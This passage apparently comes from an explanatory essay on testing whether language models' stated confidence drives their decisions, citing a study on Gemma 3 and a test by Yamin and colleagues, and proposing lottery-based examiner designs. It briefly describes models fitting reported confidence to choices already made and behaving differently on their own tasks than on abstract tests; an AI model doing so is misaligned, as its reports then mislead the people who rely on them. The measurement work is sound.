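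Agreement between confidence and choice can also mislead if the model adjusts its confidence to fit a choice it has already made. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how much confidence varied with a model's correctness and with its choice to answer or abstain. For Gemma 3 on a set of short factual questions, the choice accounted for 35% of the variation in one measure of confidence after allowing for correctness, while correctness accounted for 0.2%. Such a model would appear to act on its confidence even if the confidence had no influence on the choice.

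Yamin and colleagues devised a test that doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. They asked for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, so neither could influence the other. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about a patient's condition, the model's decision shouldn't help predict the condition any further. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 40% chance of diabetes but recommends treatment for only one group. If diabetes turns out to be more common in that group, the model used information that its stated probability left out. This holds however much the model dislikes risk, as long as its preferences don't vary with the patient's details.

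In four medical settings, the models' decisions contained such information, though only a little for the strongest models. A model that gives random probabilities and makes random decisions would also pass the test, so passing isn't enough to show good judgment. Yamin and colleagues also check that the decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

An examiner can also separate the three explanations for the declined contract by changing the offer. The examiner could multiply both stakes by ten, which makes a small, fixed amount of effort unimportant, or replace the task with a lottery that has a known 80% chance of winning.

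| Why the agent declined | Stakes ten times larger | Lottery with a known 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| It dislikes losses | Declines | Declines |
| The attempt has a small hidden cost | Accepts | Accepts |
| It really expects 45% | Declines | Accepts |

A more direct method is to let the agent choose between a prize for completing the task and the same prize for winning a lottery. The examiner varies the lottery's odds until the agent switches. Since the prize is the same and the agent can't lose anything either way, the switching point reflects how likely it thinks it is to complete the task, not its attitude to risk. A hidden preference for avoiding effort would still lower the switching point, unless the agent has to attempt the task whichever prize it chooses. A language model may also treat the lottery as a textbook exercise and calculate the expected value, but handle offers about its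 own work differently. The examiner should therefore check that the agent's choices on real tasks follow the belief measured this way.
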